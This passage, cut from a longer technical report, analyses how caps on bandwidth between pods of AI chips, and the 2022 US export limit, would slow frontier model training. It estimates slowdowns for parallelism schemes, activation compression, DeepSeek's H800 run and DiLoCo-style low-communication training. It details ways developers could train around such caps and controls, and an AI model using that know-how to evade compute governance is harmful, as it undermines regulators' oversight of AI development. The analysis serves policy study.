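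So 130 GB/s overstates the bandwidth a flexible developer needs for this run by a factor of almost five. The advantage of a mixture over data parallelism alone shrinks as the batch grows, because a larger batch reduces gradient traffic but leaves activation traffic per token unchanged. With a batch ten times as large, data parallelism alone needs 13 GB/s, and the best mixture, with two pods per copy, needs about 8 GB/s.

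If a developer uses more pods to train a larger model, the pipeline becomes more attractive. Suppose every pod holds about as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, at the same width. Each pod then needs 1.4 GB/s, whether the pipeline has 3 pods or 100, because adding pods adds layers without changing the number of tokens that pass through per second.

Scher and Thiergart considered such a pipeline as a way around their cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s). In their example, 128 pods of 128 H100s train a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with a width of only 5,000 to keep the activations small. Each token's activation is 10 KB, so the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the activations 100-fold would raise that to 1,250, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

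The two models differ in size, so that comparison does not give the slowdown factor. If each pod holds as many weights as Llama, the whole model has about 52 trillion, and the 128 pods would process only about 21,000 tokens per second even without a cap. The capped rate of 1,250 tokens per second is about 17 times slower. Middle pods must also send gradients back within the same 125 KB/s, which raises the factor to about 34. The run would be impractical even without a cap, because 15.6 trillion tokens would take over 20 years. But a developer with many more pods, or much faster ones, would face a slowdown factor in the tens, not thousands, if 100-fold compression works and the model can be that narrow. At Llama's width of 16,384, the factor would be about 110.

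### Training over ordinary internet links

Ryabinin and colleagues showed early on that pipelines can work over slow connections. They pointed out that multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, while the result has only n² values to send. They called this the square-cube law. To test it, they ran pipeline stages on V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA chip, with 500 Mb/s links. The GPUs were busy only 18% of the time with layers as wide as those of the original BERT model, but 82% of the time with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288). Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, about the delay between continents, lowered the GPT-3 figure to 60%.

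They then trained a language model on 400 T4s, low-power GPUs that a cloud provider could withdraw at any moment. Their system, SWARM, runs each stage of the model on many machines and sends each microbatch to whichever machine in the next stage is available. When a stage falls behind, SWARM moves machines to it from other stages. The model had only 1 billion weights because many layers shared the same ones, but it took as much computing as an ordinary model with about 13 billion. The activations crossed the network at 8-bit precision. Over about four weeks, the model learned at a rate similar to a data-parallel baseline on 128 A100s.

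These figures don't apply to current hardware. One H100 running a single layer as wide as GPT-3's would need about 14 Gb/s, nearly 30 times the speed of the links in the V100 test. A developer can lower this requirement by giving each location more layers or by compressing the activations.

### Compressed activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. An error in one pod's gradient partly averages out against the errors of other pods. An error in an activation goes straight into the next layer and then through all the layers after it. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with depth under some conditions. When they compressed activations 100-fold by keeping only the largest values, by a low-rank approximation or by reducing numerical precision, training failed. (Precision alone cannot even reach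 100-fold, since a 16-bit number can shrink only to 1 bit.)

Their own method changes the model so that its activations are easy to compress. It restricts certain matrices in each layer so that everything the layers add to an activation lies in a small shared subspace. For a model of width 4,096, the sender transmits 40 coordinates in that subspace instead of 4,096 values. The rest of the activation depends only on the token and its position in the text, so the receiver can look it up. The reconstruction is exact, but the restricted model has less freedom to learn.

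Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion weights over 80 Mb/s links at 592 tokens per second with compression and 36 without it. Over 100 Gb/s links, the speed was 603 tokens per second. They also trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on 64 GPUs in four regions of the world, with links of 60 to 350 Mb/s. With compression, training was as fast as on a cluster in one region and 13 times faster than without it. They reported no loss of quality.

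Other researchers have since found a loss. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same method for longer and compared them with uncompressed models after equal training time. At 100-fold compression and above, the gap in prediction error grew to 0.40–0.45 nats in models of 2 and 3.5 billion weights with eight or more stages. Their own method, which places a small compressing network at each boundary and lets part of the activation bypass it unchanged, held the gap to 0.24–0.30 nats. The bypass preserves the residual connection, the direct path through a model's layers that makes deep networks trainable. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) likewise attributes most of the damage from compression to breaking that path.

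The gap was smaller in an 8-billion-weight model with seven stages, at 0.15 nats for the new method and 0.19 for Subspace Networks after 11 billion tokens. A gap of 0.15 nats means the model assigns the correct next token about 14% less probability on average. The gap also shrank considerably when the 2-billion-weight model had fewer boundaries. This matters for a cap because a pipeline of 128-chip pods has few boundaries, since each pod holds many layers.

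Milder compression increases prediction error less. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) let each boundary learn its own subspace during training. With 8-fold compression, a model of 1 billion weights had a prediction error 1.4% to 2% higher than without compression, compared with about 14% to 15% higher for Subspace Networks. A further step took the compression to 16-fold and raised the error by only 2.3% to 3%. But the model's average score on four standard tests then fell from 44 to about 32, and random guessing would give 31. This drop is hard to reconcile with the small increase in prediction error, which makes the 16-fold result unreliable.

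The largest public run of this kind is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained with Subspace Networks in 2026. The model has 8.6 billion weights split into seven stages and was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The run used about 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs on internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized H100 cluster with the same computing power would have, and its final prediction error was close to that of a centralized run. With a width of 5,120 and about 100-fold compression, roughly 100 bytes per token crossed each boundary between stages. At the whole run's rate of 170,000 tokens per second, that is only about 17 MB/s in each direction.

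Pluralis-8B shows that 100-fold compression can work throughout a long training run, but that run used only about 1/1,500 of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. No one has published a comparable test at frontier scale. If 100-fold compression works at that scale, two pods sharing Llama would need about 14 MB/s (110 Mb/s) in each direction instead of 1.4 GB/s. With the 8-fold compression of Janson and colleagues, they would need about 170 MB/s. A developer who accepts some loss of quality from compression may have to train longer to make up for it, and the slowdown factor should include this extra training. The experiments are too small to estimate how much would be needed.

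### Which method fails first

The table compares the methods at the boundary between two pods of 128 H100s that train one model together. The figures are based on 16-bit values, no compression and, for data parallelism, Meta's 131,072 tokens per pod per step.

| Method used across the boundary | Sent in each direction | Binding rate, model shaped like Llama 3.1 405B | Binding rate, model shaped like DeepSeek-V3 |
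|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 4 activations per token and layer | 700 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s |
| Expert parallelism | 2 activations per token and expert layer | (no experts) | 770 GB/s |
| Data parallelism | 1 gradient value per weight and step | 130 GB/s | 2,400 GB/s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 1 activation per token | 1.4 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |

As the cap falls, tensor parallelism across the boundary fails first for the dense model, then data parallelism, and finally pipeline parallelism. For the sparse model, data parallelism initially needs the most bandwidth, but a batch ten times as large reduces that to 240 GB/s. A larger batch doesn't reduce the bandwidth that tensor and expert parallelism need. Developers lose little by not using these two across the boundary, because both can run at full speed inside a pod.

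A per-chip cap removes that option, but developers can still divide the model differently. Under a cap of 1 Gb/s per chip, they would drop tensor parallelism, which would slow training 300-fold, and give each H100 one whole layer of Llama. A layer's training state takes about 52 GB of the chip's 80 GB. To run at full speed, each chip would then need about 1.4 GB/s for the pipeline and another 1 GB/s for the gradient exchange, so the cap would slow training about 19-fold. With 126 stages and only 16 sequences per copy, the chips would also be idle for nearly eight times as long as they compute, unless the developer used a larger batch or outdated weights. The 300-fold figure is therefore not a safe estimate of how much such a cap would slow training.

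### Models too large for one pod

Under a boundary cap, a developer whose model fits in one pod can choose between exchanging gradients and exchanging activations between pods. If the training state does not fit, no single pod can run all the layers, so each token's activations have to pass from pod to pod. This is also true of low-communication training, because it reduces traffic between complete copies of the model but not within a copy.

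Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* analyzes a model with 60 trillion weights, about ten times its estimate of the size of current frontier models. Each pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with a total of 13.5 TB of GPU memory. The training state would fill 36 racks at 8 bytes per weight, or 71 at the conventional 16. Lucid Computing bases its slowdown estimate on the activations that a pipeline across these racks would have to send.

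The alternative, ZeRO-3 across pods, moves the weights instead of the activations. In Lucid Computing's example, a pod would have to receive about 120 TB per step. At Lucid's proposed cap of 125 MB/s, the transfer would take 11 days, while the computing for that step takes about 9 seconds.

A pod can also hold a larger model if it stores part of the training state in slower memory, such as the main memory of its servers. Lucid Computing's model needs 16 racks instead of 36 when that memory is counted. This method, called offloading, slows training, but not always by much. When Ryabinin and colleagues compared it with their pipeline over 500 Mb/s links, offloading took 62% longer per batch for layers of GPT-3's width and was 24% faster for layers a third as wide. If a regulator relies on pods being too small for a frontier model, the limit has to cover all the memory and storage in the pod,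 not just the GPU memory.

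## The 600 GB/s export limit of 2022 and the models trained under it

The United States imposed a per-chip cap from October 2022 to November 2023, when its export rules blocked sales to China of AI chips that combined high computing power with links of 600 GB/s or more. NVIDIA sold versions with slower links instead, and DeepSeek trained one of the strongest models of 2024 on them. The slower links probably raised the cost of that training run by less than a third.

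### The rule and the chips built to pass it

The limit comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. First, its connections to all other chips except memory had a combined speed of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Second, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, was at least 4,800. A chip reaches that threshold with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The Bureau reviewed most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

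The 600 GB/s limit counts traffic in both directions. That is 300 GB/s each way, six times the speed of a 400 Gb/s network adapter, so the limit targeted NVLink rather than the network between servers.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could make a chip legal to export by lowering either figure. According to Berkeley Lab, a lower tier of the same rule covered any chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s of link speed. But that tier required licences mainly for sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea.

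Gregory Allen (2025) reports in *DeepSeek*, written testimony to a US House committee, that officials expected Chinese customers to have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also thought NVIDIA would need several years to design a chip that stayed below only one of the thresholds. But NVIDIA builds its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their links, without changing the processors, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 is the corresponding version of the H100.

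| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations/s | Computing power as the rule counts it | NVLink, both directions | NVLink, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | about 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| H20 (sold after the 2023 rule) | 148 | about 2,400 | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |

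Press reports have given different link speeds for the H800. The table uses the figure that DeepSeek's own engineers gave in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which is 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction. They could use about 160 GB/s of that 200. The rule also counted the port that connects a chip to its network adapter. On an H800 this port adds about 128 GB/s, counting both directions, for a total of roughly 530 GB/s.

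The 2022 rule did not require NVIDIA to slow the H800's connections to other servers. Each of DeepSeek's H800s had its own 400 Gb/s network adapter, as fast as those on Meta's H100s.

### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained this mixture-of-experts model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight.

The company did not use tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues call inefficient on the H800's slower NVLink. The earlier formula for tensor traffic implies that eight chips sharing a layer of a model this narrow would each need about 87 GB/s in each direction. Merging their results over an H800's links would add about 43% to the computing time, compared with 19% over an H100's.

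Tensor parallelism also saves memory, so without it DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways. It recomputed some intermediate values during the backward pass instead of storing them, and stored others in 8-bit form. It kept the optimizer's running averages at 16 bits instead of 32, and moved an extra, smoothed copy of the weights to the servers' main memory.

Instead, DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. This made groups of 1,024 GPUs, and two such groups trained in parallel.

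The router in each expert layer chooses from 256 experts, 32 on each server. A token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each activation then crosses the network at most four times, and NVLink distributes it within each server.

In the time the network takes to deliver one activation, an H800's NVLink can pass on about 3.2 copies. A token that uses eight experts on four servers needs two copies per server. By the technical report's calculation, DeepSeek could have used up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead, so the slowed NVLink had spare capacity for this traffic. The network between servers was the tighter limit, and an H100 cluster with the same network adapters would have had the same limit.

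DeepSeek also sent activations to the experts in an 8-bit format and returned the results at 16 bits, which reduced expert traffic by a quarter. Together with the four-server limit, this cuts the traffic between servers from the 27 MB per token calculated earlier to at most about 10 MB.

The company also used 8-bit arithmetic for most of its matrix multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. In trials on two smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%. The 8-bit arithmetic saved chip-hours but did not help with slow links, because faster computation leaves less time for data transfers to run in the background.

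Expert communication still took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to run the two at the same time. It pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another. While the chips compute attention or run the experts for one microbatch, the other's activations or gradients are in transit. DualPipe also feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, which shortens its idle time. Overlapping the two hid nearly all the communication time, but 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU had to handle data transfers instead of computing.

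### What the cap cost

DeepSeek-V3's main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours over 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million, which would cost $5.6 million at the technical report's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The model outperformed other open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with less than a tenth of Llama's training operations. Allen considers DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American models of summer 2024.

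No one has published results from the same run on H100s, so the slowdown has to be estimated. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that US restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS interprets this as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s.

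DeepSeek's measurements make the upper end of that range implausible. Its GPUs averaged 385 to 432 trillion useful operations per second, depending on how one counts attention. If slower links had quadrupled the GPU time needed for the run, H100s with full-speed links would have had to average at least 1,540 trillion, or 78% of their peak speed even in 8-bit arithmetic. By comparison, Meta achieved 41% of the H100's 16-bit peak. Liang may have had other disadvantages in mind, such as less efficient models or poorer data.

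Another way to estimate the cost is to add up the time that DeepSeek visibly lost to communication. Zhao and colleagues report that a training step took 19.9 seconds and that the pipeline was idle for 2.1 of them. Assigning 20 of 132 processing units to data transfers used up to another 15% of the computing capacity. If faster links had eliminated both losses, a step would have taken about 15.2 seconds, so the slowdown factor is 1.3. The lost time comes to about 640,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at the same rental price.

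The true factor is probably lower, because an H100 cluster with the same adapters would still have needed a pipeline and moved activations between servers. However, the estimate leaves out the engineers' time and any harm to the model from the four-server limit.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the per-chip cap that would have slowed this run. Each GPU processed about 1,540 tokens per second and sent 10 MB per token between servers and about 20 MB over NVLink, for an average of about 46 GB/s. The rule counted both directions, which brings the total to about 90 GB/s. Pipeline and gradient traffic add little. Because the traffic comes in bursts, a cap would have begun to slow the run somewhere above 90 GB/s, perhaps between 100 and 200, so the 600 GB/s limit was three to six times too high.

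All this assumes that DeepSeek really used H800s. The company would have had a reason to hide any H100s, which were never legal to sell in China, and Allen notes that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis says it has at least 10,000 of them. But he also finds strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because many of its methods make most sense on chips with slow links. He concludes that developers can train a model as good as V3 on H800s alone, whatever other chips DeepSeek owned.

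DeepSeek may have been limited more by the number of chips it had than by the bandwidth between them. Its network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. Liang said in July 2024 that the company's problem was not money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

### How the bandwidth test disappeared and came back

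Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 defeated the purpose of the rule. The government did not change the rule until October 2023. NVIDIA's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, but the share from these two chips is not known.

In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that some chips outside the old limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not lower the bandwidth threshold. A summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the rule removes interconnect bandwidth as a criterion altogether, citing public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effects. (One reply to a commenter in the rule itself says that the Bureau retains the parameter, but the new thresholds do not include it.)

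The 2023 rule placed its strictest controls on any data-centre chip with computing power of at least 4,800, regardless of interconnect bandwidth. The same controls applied to chips with at least 1,600 if their performance density, or computing power per unit of chip area, was high enough. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into an equally powerful system. A further tier covered somewhat weaker data-centre chips.

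NVIDIA responded by lowering computing speed instead. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed but the full 900 GB/s of NVLink, so its ratio of link bandwidth to computing speed is 15 times the H800's. Communication is much less likely to hold back a training run on H20s, but the developer needs nearly seven times as many chips to match the H800's peak speed. The H20's fast links and memory also make it well suited to running trained models.

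In April 2025, the US government restricted the H20 too. The new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to NVIDIA's account, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs as US gov't chokes off*. The government cited the H20's possible use in supercomputers, and also restricted AMD's MI308. NVIDIA (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

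The restriction soon changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of July the government had signalled it might allow H20 sales to China again. In Senate testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026, David Feith argued that US policy on advanced chips had become less clear.

The April 2025 requirement appears to be the last US chip control based on interconnect bandwidth. The government communicated it to individual companies and set no general figure in GB/s. As of late 2026, the published thresholds do not appear to include a test like the one from 2022.

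### Too high a number, or the wrong kind of cap

The DeepSeek run supports the view that 600 GB/s was too high. The limit matched the NVLink speed of the A100, the leading chip then on sale, and had no evident connection to what a training run needs. It also wasn't adjusted for rising computing speeds. Relative to its computing power, an H800 has less than a quarter of the A100's link bandwidth, yet DeepSeek used H800s to train a leading model efficiently.

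A limit of 100 GB/s would have forced DeepSeek to accept a slower run or redesign its model. But the company could have used fewer experts per token, restricted each token's experts to fewer servers, or trained a dense model, which has no expert traffic. By the earlier estimate, a developer limited to 1 Gb/s per chip could still train Llama 3.1 405B by putting one layer on each chip, though training would take about 19 times as long. A cap well above 1 Gb/s would also interfere with running large models for users.

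The rule also did not limit the size of a cluster, so DeepSeek could use 2,048 H800s in one training run. An export rule can hardly limit cluster size, because it applies to each chip at the time of sale. A boundary cap depends on how the buyer connects the chips afterwards, so enforcing it requires either inspectors or restrictions built into the hardware.

A boundary cap would have affected this run much more. DeepSeek's cluster would have filled 16 pods of 128 chips. The company's arrangement would have sent about 90 GB/s in each direction out of every pod in the middle of the pipeline. A mixture of pipeline and data parallelism, with two pods per copy of the model, would need about 40 GB/s. At 1.3 GB/s, the cap that slows the Llama run a hundredfold, even that mixture would run about 30 times more slowly.

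DeepSeek would then do better to train in a single pod and leave the others idle. With its compact number formats, the training state takes up about 9 TB, so it would barely fit in the 10 TB of memory on a pod's 128 H800s. The run would take 16 times as long, or 2.4 years instead of 54 days. No cap on bandwidth between pods of that size could slow the run further, so for a model this efficient, a regulator would have to limit pod size as well as link bandwidth.

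## Training methods that need far less communication

Llama's pods need 130 GB/s if the copies exchange gradients after every step. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each copy trains alone for dozens or hundreds of steps before the copies combine their changes. Compression also makes each exchange smaller. Together, the two methods cut traffic between pods by a factor of hundreds or thousands. A cap of 1.3 GB/s per pod, which slows ordinary data parallelism a hundredfold, may therefore barely slow a developer who uses both.

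### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning, which trains one model across many phones without collecting their data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All pods start with the same weights.
2. Each pod trains its copy on its own data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, without contacting the other pods.
3. Each pod subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result, called the outer gradient, has one value per weight.
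4. The pods average their outer gradients, either directly or through a server.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies this average to the starting weights, and all pods begin the next round from the result.

The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which adds a share of the previous rounds' updates to the current one. Plain averaging of the weights worked worse.

Each exchange involves as many values as an ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every H steps. If compression also makes each exchange c times smaller, the average traffic and the binding rate both fall by a factor of H × c.

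In the main experiment, DiLoCo trained eight copies of a model with 150 million weights, using H = 500, and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Data parallelism with the same data and computing reached 15.30. But a single copy that used the same computing to take eight times as many steps reached 14.72, so DiLoCo saved time and traffic but used its computing less efficiently than one long run.

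DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each pod keeps the starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum. For Llama 3.1 405B, that adds about 3.2 TB to the 6.5 TB of training state, which would nearly fill the 10 TB of GPU memory in a pod of 128 H100s. The pod needs the extra values only during an exchange, so they can stay in the servers' main memory the rest of the time.

### Exchanging the model piece by piece

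In the original method, the pods stop every H steps and exchange everything at once, so over a slow link the chips sit idle until the transfer ends. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this waiting by dividing the model into fragments of three layers, each exchanged on its own schedule. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the pods exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250.

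The pods keep training while a fragment is in transit. A few steps later, they apply the outer update and blend the result with the weights that have changed in the meantime. A delay of up to 10 steps raised the prediction error by less than 0.2%.

The team compared this method with data parallelism on a model with 1 billion weights trained on 250 billion tokens, using two copies of the model, H = 100 and 4 bits per value. Both methods ended with the same prediction error, 2.45. Data parallelism exchanged 4,418 TB and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 TB, about 400 times less. This matches H × c, where c is 4 because values were compressed from 16 bits to 4.

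The run takes 6.75 hours with unlimited bandwidth. They also estimated that over a 1 Gb/s link it would take 1,097 hours with data parallelism, a slowdown factor of 163, and 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, a factor of 1.3.

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every pod wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, let each pod train at its own pace, without waiting for pods that fail or fall behind. The pods send one fragment at a time to a central program, the syncer. The syncer updates a fragment once a minimum number of pods (one in most experiments) have sent theirs and a short grace period has passed. It gives more weight to pods that have processed more text, then sends the updated fragment back.

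In a speed test, eight pods in four US regions trained a 12-billion-weight model about as fast as eight pods in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same long-distance links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for it.

The syncer runs on ordinary processors without AI chips, so a cap on pods of AI chips would not cover it. This supports the earlier assumption that a developer under a cap would average gradients on an uncapped server.

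### Compression and error feedback

The simplest way to compress is to round each value to fewer bits. When Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this on a model with 2 billion weights, reducing outer gradients from 16 bits to 4 raised the prediction error by 0.09%. The error rose by 32% with 2 bits and by 83% with 1 bit. Rounding alone therefore gives about fourfold compression.

Another option is to send only the largest entries of the outer gradient. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues found this clearly worse than rounding. One likely reason is that the omitted changes are lost. With error feedback, each copy instead stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's update.

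SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combines DiLoCo with all three techniques. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the version they used to train a large model over the internet. After H local steps, each copy has an outer gradient Δ and a stored remainder e from earlier rounds. It then calculates

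sent = round(largest entries of (0.95 × e + Δ))

new e = 0.95 × e + Δ − sent

The copy divides each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, picks the 64 largest of the 4,096 entries in each block, and rounds them to 2 bits. All copies then average the values that the group has sent and subtract the average from the starting weights.

Suppose one entry changes by 1 unit every round, and a copy sends only entries above 5 units. The stored remainder grows to 1, then 1.95, then 2.85, and in the sixth round the total reaches 5.3, so the copy sends it. Without error feedback, this steady change would never reach the other copies.

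Error feedback with a factor of 0.95 loses some information, although Lidin and colleagues write that it avoids this. The remainder shrinks by 5% per round, so it can never exceed 20 times the change per round. If the threshold in the example were above 20 units, the copy would never send that entry.

For each selected entry, the copy sends 12 bits for its position in the block and 2 bits for its value. A block takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 bits for sending all 4,096 entries at 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues therefore give the compression as 146 times. The 130 GB/s figure for Llama is based on 16-bit gradients, and compared with those the compression is only 73 times.

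### Two models trained over the internet

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model with 10 billion weights, was the first large test. According to Lidin and colleagues, up to 14 sites with eight H100s each trained it on 1 trillion tokens, with H = 100 and 8-bit values. In each round, the sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes on the exchange. They were computing 82% of the time, so waiting alone slowed training by a factor of about 1.2.

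Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain system scored the updates and paid for useful ones. With H = 30, each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. The chips were computing 94.5% of the time, so waiting slowed training by a factor of about 1.06.

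Participants came and went throughout the run. At least 70 contributed at some point, and an average round combined updates from 16.9 of them. DiLoCo tolerates missed updates well. In one of the 2023 experiments, each copy randomly missed half of its exchanges, and perplexity rose by only 2.1%.

Covenant-72B performed about as well as two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2, an open model with 65 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, compared with 84.3 for LLaMA-2-70B and 82.9 for K2. LLaMA-2-70B was trained on nearly twice as much data, but it dates from 2023 and its data were different. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, so we can't use it to determine how much extra computing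 the method needed.

The figures for network speed are also hard to reconcile. Each participant's compressed update is about 2 GB, so with 20 participants, each has to download 38 GB of updates from the others per round. Lidin and colleagues assume a download limit of 500 Mb/s per node, at which this would take about ten minutes, not 70 seconds. The times would roughly match if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

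A participant sent an average of about 1.6 MB/s and received about 30 MB/s over a round. Data parallelism at the same pace, with 16-bit gradients and a central server, would have needed about 3.6 GB/s in each direction. The method cut outgoing traffic by a factor of about 2,200 but incoming traffic by a factor of only about 120.

### How much quality suffers

Several experiments compare low-communication training with ordinary training more directly. In the table, "prediction error" is the final loss in nats, and the second number in each comparison is for data parallelism.

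| Run | Weights | Copies | H | Bits sent per weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (2023) | 150 million | 8 | 500 | uncompressed | perplexity 15.02 vs 15.30 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 | 100 | 8 | no matched run |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 4 | prediction error 2.45 vs 2.45 |
| Streaming DiLoCo (2025) | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 4 | prediction error 2.26 vs 2.25 |
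| Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | 16 | text tests 68.0 vs 67.8, image tests 55.3 vs 56.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | up to 20 | 30 | 0.22 | no matched run |

The differences are small, but the controlled runs used few copies and mild compression. Quality falls as copies train alone for longer, because they drift apart. In the 2023 experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50. More copies make the problem worse. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues varied both settings and obtained these prediction errors:

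| Weights | Data parallelism | 2 copies, H = 30 | 2 copies, H = 100 | 4 copies, H = 30 | 4 copies, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| 300 million | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.83 | 2.84 | 2.87 |
| 1 billion | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.53 |

With four copies and H = 100, the gap shrinks from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.04 for the largest. The gap also shrinks with longer training, from 0.06 after 25 billion tokens to 0.02 after 250 billion in separate runs of the 1-billion-weight model with the same settings.

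Closing even a gap of 0.02 in prediction error would take roughly 30% more training, a slowdown factor of about 1.3. This estimate is interpolated from ordinary training, where increasing the data from 100 to 250 billion tokens reduced the error by 0.07. It is rough because the published errors are rounded. The runs with four copies also used a larger total batch, which may account for part of the gap.

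Many copies are hard to combine because their outer gradients are almost perpendicular to one another, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√M as long as each vector. With 16 copies, the average is a quarter as long as each copy's change, and with 128 copies it would be about 9% as long. Simple averaging therefore cancels most of the movement unless the developer retunes the outer optimizer.

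They fix this by averaging the lengths and directions separately, then recombining them. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-weight model, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. Eight copies scored 37.6, so using 16 still caused some loss, although the text scores were about equal. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce the loss.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues report that the version of DiLoCo tested in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) did worse than ordinary data-parallel training, and they conclude that later fine-tuning does not repair such a deficit. Their own models performed about as well as the baseline after fine-tuning.

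*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to predict quality at larger scales. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses its results to estimate how much computing low-communication training wastes. In Rahman's estimates, the waste from a large H and the waste from many copies both shrink as models grow. For a model of 250 billion weights, H = 50 wastes about 9% of the computing. Averaging many copies wastes between 10% and 85%, depending on the size of the model and the number of copies, and is the largest source of waste in most of the scenarios.

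An 85% loss would slow training by a factor of nearly 7, before counting any time spent waiting for data. But Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, and some of the scenarios extrapolate to 250 times as many copies. The loss for 128 copies of a model like Llama 3.1 405B is unknown.

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using fewer pods for longer. If 16 pods train Llama instead of 128, the run takes about a year and a half instead of 67 days but uses the same number of chip-hours. With the same total batch, the binding rate falls by another factor of eight. A large loss from using many copies would therefore delay the developer more than it would increase the chip-hours needed.

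### What is left of the 130 GB/s

The next table applies different reductions in communication to a pod of 128 H100s that trains Llama 3.1 405B with 127 other pods. It assumes that the savings multiply and that quality does not suffer.

| Method | Reduction in traffic | Binding rate per pod | Cap for a hundredfold slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit gradients | 1 | 130 GB/s | 1.3 GB/s |
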